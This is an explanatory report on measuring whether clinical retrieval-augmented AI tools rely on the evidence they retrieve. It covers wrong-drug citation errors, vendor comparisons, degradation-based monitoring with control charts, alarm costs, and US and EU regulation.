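Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, named this failure and measured it in 13 models with a benchmark that varied several conditions in combination. In the hardest conditions, the failure rate ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Models with extra medical or biomedical training had rates as high as 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specialisation makes the failure worse. The peak figure alone shows only that specialisation doesn't prevent the failure.

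They designed those conditions to provoke the failure, but they also found it in a deployed RAG system, in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs (about 58). For recently approved drugs the rate was 13.6%. One likely reason is that a search finds few publications about a new drug and makes up the rest with publications about related, older drugs. The model has also learned little about the new drug that would contradict the older drugs' results.

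Automated checks tend to miss the error because the figure, the disease and the citation all match the document. Whether the answer is strictly faithful depends on its wording. The trial doesn't support the claim "The new drug produced a response in 45% of patients", so a careful judge should reject it. "A trial found a response rate of 45%" is true, and misleads only as an answer to the question asked.

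Either way, the answer depends on the evidence. If a tester changed the figure in the trial to 30%, the tool would presumably report 30% and pass the test.

Caruzzo and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. When they removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, misattribution disappeared and every remaining failure was an invention. The disappearance was almost inevitable, since a model can't misattribute another drug's results if the prompt contains none. The remaining inventions are more informative, because they show that removing misleading evidence doesn't necessarily make a model abstain. The researchers conclude that the same trigger produces both failures.

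A dependence curve based on accuracy can hide a change in the kind of error a tool makes. Imagine a tool that misattributes evidence in 20 of 100 answers when it has all its documents, and invents evidence in 20 of 100 when the drug-specific results are removed. Its error rate is 20% both times, so plotting only that rate would suggest that the documents made no difference, even though the kind of failure changed. Testers therefore need to record the kind of failure as well as the number at each degradation level.

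The proposed remedy is to check that the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. In a comparison with human judgements, 97.0% of the answers the check flagged were cases of misattribution, and the check caught 98.7% of all such cases. Caruzzo and colleagues say that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

The 97.0% depends on how common misattribution is, so it would not hold everywhere. If half the answers in a test set were misattributed, these figures would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 3% of the good answers. With the same error rates in a system where 7.8% of answers are misattributed, about 73% of the warnings would be right, which would still be very useful.

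### General models against specialised tools

The best-known measurements of commercial tools compare them with general models. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature, and the company estimates that 40% of physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI is a similar tool from the makers of the UpToDate reference site. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* that general models did better than both.

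*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes three comparisons made by the NYU team. Two used the public benchmarks MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions like those in the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, which grades free-text answers against criteria that physicians wrote. For the third, twelve physicians rated answers to 100 questions based on real queries from doctors, without knowing which system had produced each answer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed the clinical tools on all three.

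Both vendors objected. OpenEvidence argued that the general models had seen the benchmarks in training, a concern the paper's peer reviewers had also raised. That objection doesn't apply to the 100 real questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most compelling part. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce that part, and the NYU team had released only its scoring rubric and some sample questions.

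Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, corrected one of the study's results, a headline score of about 88 on HealthBench. When they reran GPT-5.2, it scored 46.5 on the full benchmark and 90.9 on Consensus, a subset with fewer criteria and no penalties. The published score is therefore almost certainly from the subset.

They also argue that no model could score 88 on the full benchmark, because the benchmark's own "ideal" answers score only about 47. This argument is less convincing, because the ideal answers don't set a ceiling. On the subset, they scored about 82 and GPT-5.2 scored higher.

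The correction changes the scale of the result but provides no new evidence about the ranking. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did not rerun the clinical tools because, they say, the tools have no API (an interface that lets software send questions automatically).

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking. Physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again without knowing which tool had written which answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21.1 points lower than its share of losses.

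| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | A ChatGPT system for organisations | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, at one institution | 149, in 36 states |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

Each kind of tool won on questions that clinicians had asked that kind of tool. Clinicians may well use the two for different purposes, as Feng and colleagues suggest, and the versions of the general models also differed. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey for the second study, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. However, none of the researchers was affiliated with the company, and its tool also won on HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin (14.1 points on accuracy).

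### Why these scores don't measure dependence

Neither comparison can show whether a tool's answers depend on its documents, because the systems also differ in their underlying models, instructions, searches and libraries. A clinical tool may perform worse than a general model because it ignores good documents, follows bad ones or runs on a weaker model. Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search, so their study did not compare retrieval with no retrieval.

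Ratings of the sources also don't show whether the model used them. OpenEvidence's largest advantage in the main analysis was 38.8 points for "source quality", but the physicians in that analysis saw only the text of the answers, without the citations. Although some answers name a guideline in the text, the physicians were mostly judging how well sourced an answer sounded. A second group saw the citations and gave broadly similar ratings, but a physician who sees a good citation still can't tell whether the model used it.

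Accuracy is an especially poor measure of whether a model relies on the evidence it is given when the model can answer correctly without it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru showed this by giving models access to a knowledge graph. A model wrote queries to the graph, and the results were added to the prompt. They tested the models on MedQA exam questions, 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease, and 80 invented facts of the same kind.

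| Questions | GPT-4.1-nano: without / with the graph | GPT-5.2: without / with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 71.3% / 72.7% | 92.7% / 92.0% |
| Textbook facts | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Invented facts | 22.5% / 100% | 31.2% / 100% |

Only the results on invented facts, which the models couldn't have memorised, show that they could use the graph. Both researchers have email addresses at Samyama, whose graph database they tested, but the exam results are not favourable to it.

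These results also suggest caution in using new drugs to test whether a model depends on the evidence it is given. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked which of several recent drugs treats a given condition, using 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026. Most of the models predated the approvals, yet they got about 84% right without the graph. Under the international naming system, the ending of a drug's name often indicates its type, so a model can work out that a name ending in "-penem" belongs to an antibiotic. The name pivekimab sunirine gives no such hint that the drug treats a rare blood cancer, and the models were right about it in only one of 12 attempts. A question about a new drug's dose would be a better test, because the name doesn't indicate the dose.

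Vendors still advertise accuracy. In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Months earlier, the company had criticised the NYU team for using the same benchmark. OpenEvidence also released three new production models when it announced the score, so both June comparisons describe an older version of its tool.

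### What outsiders can't change

Tests of dependence require control over the evidence. *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, for example, compares a clinical model's answers to prompts that are identical except for the evidence. A doctor or researcher using a commercial tool can choose the question, but the company's software chooses the documents. The user can't delete a guideline or replace it with a random page. The user also can't switch off the search to get the closed-book answer, which is needed to locate a reversion point.

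Evaluators may need a company's permission even to send questions in bulk, and the company can give access to one group and refuse another. Feng and colleagues used an OpenEvidence API, although Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had described the clinical tools as having none. OpenEvidence says that the NYU team had asked for an API to build a competing product, that it refused, and that the team did not disclose this conflict of interest. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its study and had disclosed its relevant interests under the institution's and the journal's policies.

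An ordinary API wouldn't be enough for a degradation test, because it returns answers without letting the tester choose the documents. The tester also needs to know that the model hasn't changed between runs. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026. Even a named model may change. GPT-5.2 scored 94.2% on MedQA in the NYU study and 90.0% when Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested it on the same questions four months later. They attribute the gap to changes in the model.

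Outsiders can still run some tests. A pharmacist can open each citation and check that it concerns the right drug, which would catch many of the errors that Caruzzo and colleagues describe. Experts can also look for wrong answers. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence's mistakes about medications, which included a dangerously high dose and misread research. The misread research suggests that the tool used its evidence badly, but a wrong dose could come from the model's memory, an unsuitable page or a misreading of the right page, and the answer alone may not show which.

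A user could also paste an edited guideline into the question and see whether the dose changes. This tests how the tool treats text from its users, which it may handle differently from retrieved text. A user could also ask the same question before and after a real guideline revision. If the tool keeps giving the old dose, either its search missed the new guideline or the model didn't follow it. If the dose changes, the tool may have retrieved the revision, or the company may have installed a newer model trained on it.

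New features for judging sources don't remove these limits. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that rates the quality of medical literature using GRADE, an established system for judging how far to trust research findings. The ratings help a clinician distinguish a strong trial from a weak one, but a model can still cite a strong trial for a dose it recalled from training, or cite a strong trial of the wrong drug.

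### How rarely studies test the use of evidence

Researchers who build their own systems don't face these restrictions, but few of them check how their systems use evidence. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without pooling their results. It covers 157 healthcare studies from January 2024 to mid-May 2026.

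| What the study evaluated | Studies | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the retrieved material, separately from the answer | 47 | 29.9% |
| Whether the evidence supported the output | 41 | 26.1% |
| Support for individual claims, sentences or citations | 22 | 14.0% |
| Whether citations were correct | 12 | 7.6% |
| Handling of conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |
| Use in a realistic workflow, a prospective study or deployment | 17 | 10.8% |

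Every system in the review retrieved evidence to answer from, but nearly three quarters of the studies (116) included no check that the evidence supported the output. Without such a check, a rise in accuracy could come from a better prompt or answer format rather than the documents.

These figures probably overstate how many studies measured whether a model depends on the retrieved text. The reviewers counted a study under evidence support if it checked the output against that text, but an answer from memory can also match the text and pass. They had no separate category for experiments that remove or swap the documents. Only nine studies included the closest equivalent, a test with conflicting evidence, which shows which source a model follows.

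The 17 studies in the last row all included a workflow pilot or user study, but only two were prospective clinical studies and only three covered real deployment or monitoring afterwards. The reviewers found that studies in workflow and prospective settings seldom checked individual claims or conflicting evidence. A system can therefore reach clinicians after being tested for accuracy and convenience, but not for how it handles documents that are missing or contradict each other.

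The review would have missed tests that companies keep private, and its search ended before the wrong-entity study and both commercial comparisons came out. Still, none of the sources reviewed includes a degradation test that a vendor or hospital has published for a clinical tool in use. In the closest vendor test, Do Rosario and colleagues asked their employer's product questions that its library couldn't answer, but the questions weren't clinical and the researchers didn't remove the evidence in steps. Caruzzo and colleagues did study a deployed clinical system, but they measured a rate of misattribution, not a dependence curve.

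Hospitals that run their own retrieval systems are much better placed to test them than OpenEvidence's users are, because an institution that controls its library can run the edited-guideline test on a copy of it. In 27 of the 157 studies, the library included an institution's private documents.

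## Whether the reversion point can serve as a monitoring signal

A hospital that runs its own retrieval system could measure the system's reversion point, the degradation level at which answers start to match closed-book ones, and watch whether it moves. This signal is only a proposal, since no published study appears to have tracked a reversion point over time or checked it against clinical errors.

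The closest published work covers parts of the problem. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke's hospitals that searches patient records and cites what it finds. A manual review of 187 of its claims found no fabricated content, which is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%. The study did not measure performance again after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) sets out methods for detecting when a medical model gets worse, but its framework doesn't yet cover generative models. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that the usual notions of drift don't carry over directly to language models, and that hospitals should monitor capabilities instead. Following a supplied guideline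 could be one such capability.

### Rerunning a fixed set of probes

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares the monitoring of health AI to routine quality control for imaging equipment, where technicians scan the same test object again and again. A fixed set of probe questions would work in much the same way:

1. Pharmacists write perhaps 100 questions that the hospital's guidelines answer, on both common and rare drugs.
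2. For each question, they save the relevant passages and a second version with a realistic edit, such as 125 mg in place of 250 mg everywhere the dose appears.
3. Software asks each question at five degradation levels, from intact to closed-book, ten times per level. It also asks each question ten times with the edited passages.
4. It repeats the whole run several times with nothing changed, to learn how much the results vary by chance.
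5. After any change to the model, the prompt or the document index, it runs the set again and compares each probe with its own earlier results.
6. A named person accepts the change or reverses it.

Each run takes 6,000 generations, 5,000 for the degradation levels and 1,000 for the edits. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar routine, in which a frozen test suite runs automatically whenever the model, prompt template, ranking algorithm or document collection changes. That suite tests for new factual errors and weakened refusals, among other things, so the degraded and edited passages would be an addition to it.

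A hospital won't know to rerun its probes if its model changes without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for unannounced changes by querying commercial model services every hour and comparing the token probabilities over time. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its questions) from 7 providers. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, so a hospital could use it constantly and run the expensive probes only when something seems to have changed. However, it needs token probabilities, which many services don't provide.

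Comparing each probe with its own earlier result matters because an average can improve while some answers get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this in updates within the same model family, and found no single signal that predicts which answers will get worse. But with 100 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about five probes would seem to change by chance alone, so the hospital should rerun any probe that seems to have changed before anyone investigates.

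The probes also go out of date. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against current Australian clinical policy, went through six releases between July and October 2026. The last one corrected an answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. Some releases changed the scoring, so their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. A hospital that revises its probes should run the old system on the new probes before it tests the new system. Otherwise it won't know whether the new probes or the new system changed the result.

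Probes that paste saved passages straight into the prompt test the model and its instructions, but not the search. To cover the index, the software must also send each question through the real search and check whether it returns the right passage.

### Degrading a sample of live queries

Probes cover only the questions that someone thought to write. The alternative is to degrade the evidence behind real questions, which needs no answer key:

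1. Each week, software draws 200 random queries and saves each question with the passages the tool retrieved. The copies stay inside the hospital's systems, because they may contain patient details.
2. It removes the passages in steps by a fixed rule, for example the top-ranked first, until none are left.
3. It generates ten answers at each of five levels, using the tool's own model and prompt. Clinicians never see these answers.
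4. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "500 mg twice a day" and "1 g daily in two doses" count as the same, and counts abstentions separately.
5. It measures how far the answers at each level are from the closed-book ones, and records how many queries have reverted by the halfway level.

A second model would probably do the grouping, and an update to that model could look like drift in the tool. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends tracking the versions of models that grade other models' answers and re-validating them periodically.

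Ten samples are too few to find the reversion point of a single query. If "reduce the dose" makes up 20% of the answers in two identical conditions, two sets of ten samples will still differ by 0.14 on average. A workable rule is to count a query as reverted if the distance is 0.3 or less, since chance alone produces a larger distance only about 5% of the time in this example. The rule also counts many queries with a modest real difference as reverted, so the result for any one query is unreliable. The share of reverted queries can still be compared from week to week if the rule stays the same.

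Removal tests, including this one, can't distinguish a model that ignores a guideline from one that has already learned it. Automatic edits to the live passages might help, but Fasolino found that such edits often fail.

The mix of questions also changes. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* notes that a standard chart of surgical results may raise an alarm because the patients have changed, not the surgeons. Likewise, a winter rush of questions about common antibiotics could make a tool seem to revert earlier, because the model knows those drugs well. Risk-adjusted charts account for each patient's risk, and a hospital could weight the types of question to match a fixed mix.

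### What a shift could mean

| Cause | Fixed probes | Live queries | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model already knows the guideline | Closed-book answers move towards the guideline, so the distance shrinks at every level | The same | See whether the model follows the edited passages |
| The index is failing | No change, if the passages are saved with the probes | Answers with full retrieval move towards the closed-book ones, or follow a wrong page | See whether the search finds the right passage |
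| Someone changed the instructions | The model follows more or fewer of the edits, or abstains at a different level | Reversion or abstention starts at a different level | Restore the old instructions and rerun |

A larger model probably depends less on documents about familiar subjects. In *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a retrieval tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, adding documents lowered the score on a health benchmark by 0.01 with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 with a 33-billion-parameter one. *MAM-AI* attributes the larger drop to the larger model already knowing the answers, much as Kim and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. After an upgrade to a larger model, an earlier reversion point would not necessarily mean that the tool had become less likely to follow a new guideline.

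It could mean that, however, and an accuracy score might not show it. The two trained versions of *MedAgent-R1* are almost equally accurate with their usual evidence. Without evidence, the version rewarded for faithfulness falls from 75.1% to 54.6%, while the other keeps most of its accuracy. A hospital that switched between them would see almost no change on an accuracy dashboard, but a degradation test would show a large one.

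A failing index can look like reversion. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave two small models a corrected fact together with the obsolete version. The obsolete statement did more harm than an unrelated one of the same length, and every answer it made wrong used the old value. Suppose a hospital adds the new kidney guideline but leaves the old edition in its library. If the tool recommends 500 mg both with the library and closed-book, the library answer may have come from the old edition or from the model's memory. Deleting the old edition and asking again would help show which. Some search failures also leave the reversion point unchanged. In what Julka calls retrieval lock-in, the model may depend fully on the same wrong page every time.

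### Separating drift from noise

The weekly share of reverted queries will vary even if nothing has changed. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, plots a figure like this over time with limits on either side of its normal value. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

In an invented example, 20% of the 200 weekly queries normally revert by the halfway level. The standard deviation of this share due to chance is 2.8 percentage points, so limits at three standard deviations are 11.5% and 28.5%. If the index suddenly stopped working, the share would probably rise above the upper limit within a week. But if an update raised the true share to 24%, most weekly shares would still fall within the limits, and the first alarm would take about three months on average.

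Charts that accumulate evidence notice small, lasting changes sooner. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines each new figure with the previous average:

new average = λ × this week's share + (1 − λ) × old average.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives 0.15 to 0.25 as the typical range for λ. With λ at 0.2, the average varies a third as much as the weekly figure, so the upper limit drops to 22.8%. After the rise to 24%, the average would climb to about 20.8% in the first week and 21.4% in the second, and cross the limit in about the sixth.

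A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations from normal. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied one to escalator failures and repairs. The CUSUM chart had clearly detected a change by the sixteenth observation, while a Shewhart chart missed it even with a threshold loose enough to give a false alarm every 50 observations.

Statisticians usually set the limits so that a false alarm occurs, on average, once every 200 to 370 points. For a weekly chart, that is once every four to seven years. A hospital that kept 20 such charts, one for each group of drugs, would get a false alarm every 10 to 18 weeks.

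These figures assume that the normal share is known, but the hospital has to estimate it. After ten weeks, the estimate of 20% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation of the EWMA itself. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) warns that ignoring this uncertainty sets the limits much too low and causes extra false alarms.

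No single threshold suits every case. *KAISEN* (2026) ran a CUSUM chart on clinical risk models 48 times, with thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations, and recommends none of them as a default. Higher thresholds gave fewer false alarms but later warnings. The paper advises choosing the acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, by weighing the clinical harm of a delay against the work of reviewing false alarms.

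Hospitals could build on existing monitoring practice. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that monitors its AI tools every week, using control charts among other methods. The charts track measures such as how often staff use a tool. The reversion point has not been tested as a monitoring signal.

### False alarms and costs

A chart shows that something in the tool has changed, but a clinician wants to know whether the answer on the screen rests on the supplied evidence. Suppose a test flags individual answers that don't, and 400 of 10,000 answers (4%) are ungrounded. A test with 90% sensitivity catches 360 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,600 grounded answers, that adds 480 false alarms, for a total of 840 flagged answers.

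| Ungrounded answers | False-alarm rate | Flagged out of 10,000 | Really ungrounded | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 840 | 360 | 43% |
| 1% | 5% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 4% | 1% | 456 | 360 | 79% |

In the first row, more than half the warnings are wrong even though the test sounds accurate. At five minutes each, the 840 reviews would take 70 hours. In the second row, the tool is better, but its warnings are less likely to be correct because there are fewer real failures.

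These rates are invented, and measuring them would take a large study. Pharmacists could check 500 answers against the evidence without knowing which ones the test had flagged. At a 4% failure rate, they would find only about 20 ungrounded answers. If the test had caught 18 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 70% to 99%. Checking whether the flags predict harmful errors, which are rarer, would take far more answers.

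Five levels with ten samples each require 50 extra generations per query. If the tool handles 10,000 queries a week, testing every answer would take 500,000 generations, and the clinician would have to wait for the result. Testing a sample of 200 queries would take 10,000 generations, which still doubles the weekly total. A score that needs less computation, such as LUMINA, could screen every answer first, so that only the flagged ones get the full test. With 840 flags, that would take 42,000 generations, plus the computation for screening. The full test would remove some of the false alarms but could not recover the 40 failures that the screening missed.

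### Objections to the signal

A tool sometimes answers better when it ignores its documents. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* found that, on average, 6.7% of the answers models got right from memory became wrong once they used retrieval. An alarm for reversion would therefore fire on some correct answers, and staff might learn to ignore it. But the signal is meant to show where an answer comes from, which matters even when the answer is correct, because a dose recalled correctly today can be outdated after the next guideline revision. A hospital could reduce the disruption by comparing the closed-book answer with the current guideline and treating only disagreements as urgent. That works for the probes, where someone has already looked up the right answer, but not for most live questions.

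Some tools, like Fasolino's, never revert but abstain instead. For these, the hospital can record how much evidence must be missing before the tool abstains. If a tool used to abstain with half the evidence gone and now gives a dose in the same situation, that change is a more useful warning than most movements in a reversion point, and easier to detect.

Models can also fail to use a document without reverting to memory. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names in documents with fictitious ones and examined the models' wrong answers. On questions that required reasoning, only 1.0 to 3.2% of these answers repeated the original fact, so most of the failures would not have looked like reversion. The figure may be higher for a revised dose, because the drug keeps its familiar name, which could prompt the model to recall the old number. Still, this result is a serious objection to using the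 reversion point alone. The wrong-entity error that Caruzzo and colleagues described is another, because the answer depends fully on a document about the wrong drug. The hospital should also record how often answers match neither the evidence nor the closed-book answer, and check that each citation concerns the right drug.

An average can hide a failure on rare drugs. If five of 100 probes concern rare drugs and the tool stops following the guideline on all five, the overall rate falls by only five points. The tool should also tend to revert earlier on common drugs than on rare ones, as the results from Du and colleagues suggested. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested models whose own knowledge openly conflicted with a supplied text, and found that each unit of a logarithmic popularity score lowered the odds of following the text by 31 to 40%. Reporting results for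 rare drugs separately solves the averaging problem in the fixed probes, but it hardly helps with live queries. If rare drugs make up 2% of questions, a weekly sample of 200 contains about four questions on them.

Finally, developers who know the probes may adjust the prompt until the tool passes them, without improving its answers to real users' questions. Probes that become public can also end up in a later model's training data. The hospital can keep some probes secret and replace a few every quarter, but the live sample is the better safeguard. If results improve on the probes but not on the live sample, the improvement probably comes from tuning to the probes.

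These objections weaken the case for a single number more than the case for the tests behind it. A hospital can act on the results from the edited guidelines and on the level at which abstention begins, even if the reversion point itself proves too noisy to use.

### What an alarm should trigger

The response to an alarm should depend on what the alarm is about. If it flags an answer, the tool could withhold that answer, show only the sources, or send the case for review.

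Withholding the answer suits questions where a wrong answer is dangerous and the clinician can easily look elsewhere, such as the dose of a high-risk drug. With the figures above, however, the tool would suppress 480 good answers to stop 360 bad ones. Showing only the sources loses much less information, because the clinician can still read the dose in the kidney guideline. This is safe whether or not the alarm was right, but it fails if the search found the wrong page. The tool should therefore give the title and date of each source and state plainly when it found nothing. Review by a pharmacist is the most reliable option, but it is too slow for a patient who needs treatment now. It also produces the labelled cases needed to measure the test's error rates.

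An alarm on a chart calls for a different response, because the problem isn't in any one answer. Someone should first check whether the search still finds the right passages, then rerun the probes, and then look for changes to the model or prompt. If a recent update caused the shift and the tool no longer follows edited guidelines, the hospital should reverse the update. If that isn't possible, the hospital could have the tool show only sources until someone finds the cause.

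Somebody must have the authority to take the system offline before the alarm goes off. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the head of ECRI, a US non-profit that works on healthcare safety, urged buyers of AI devices to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Many organisations seem unprepared to detect failures. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, and 35% were unsure whether they had encountered an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year. Another 31% had encountered one, and 9% reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a care decision.

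### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the answer depends largely on whether the tool is legally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, for example, so a system that writes reports on chest X-rays doesn't qualify. Under another condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on it. A literature tool that gives doctors cited answers may well qualify.

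That condition is hard to apply when a model answers from memory and attaches citations. The clinician can check the dose against the guideline, but the model didn't base the dose on it.

The FDA revised its guidance on these exclusions in January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will also ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. A dosing tool that recommends a single dose could benefit.

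The present rules for software that counts as a device have a gap. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that a manufacturer must verify a released product again when it changes the design, but that a generative model's performance may drift without any such change. The FDA acknowledged much of this in a discussion paper in August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that a device can change through its model, prompts or retrieval strategy, and suggests repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and monitoring for drift. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to models they buy from other companies, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring afterwards.

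Repeated benchmarks and sampled outputs resemble the two designs described here, but neither would necessarily test dependence on evidence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten abilities that the FDA's discussion paper proposes to benchmark. They include dosing by kidney function and knowledge of current guidelines, both of which a model can demonstrate from memory. None of the ten specifically concerns whether answers follow the retrieved documents.

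FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for manufacturers. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices, and that formal guidance could be months or years away. The main guidance documents took years to appear after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

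Meanwhile, ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had contracted it to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. The contract concerns medical devices, so it may not reach literature tools that fall under the exclusion. Existing channels for reporting problems don't suit a gradual shift either. The American Hospital Association told the FDA in a letter (AHA) that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths.

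EU law is broader, but much of it doesn't apply yet. The EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI medical devices remain in that category, except for a narrow group that makers can certify without an outside body. Whether a literature tool is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker declares.

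Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Parliament, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws. The later date applies to most medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the duty of hospitals and other users to monitor the high-risk systems they operate. The European Commission could also limit the duties before they apply where device law already gives equivalent protection, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.
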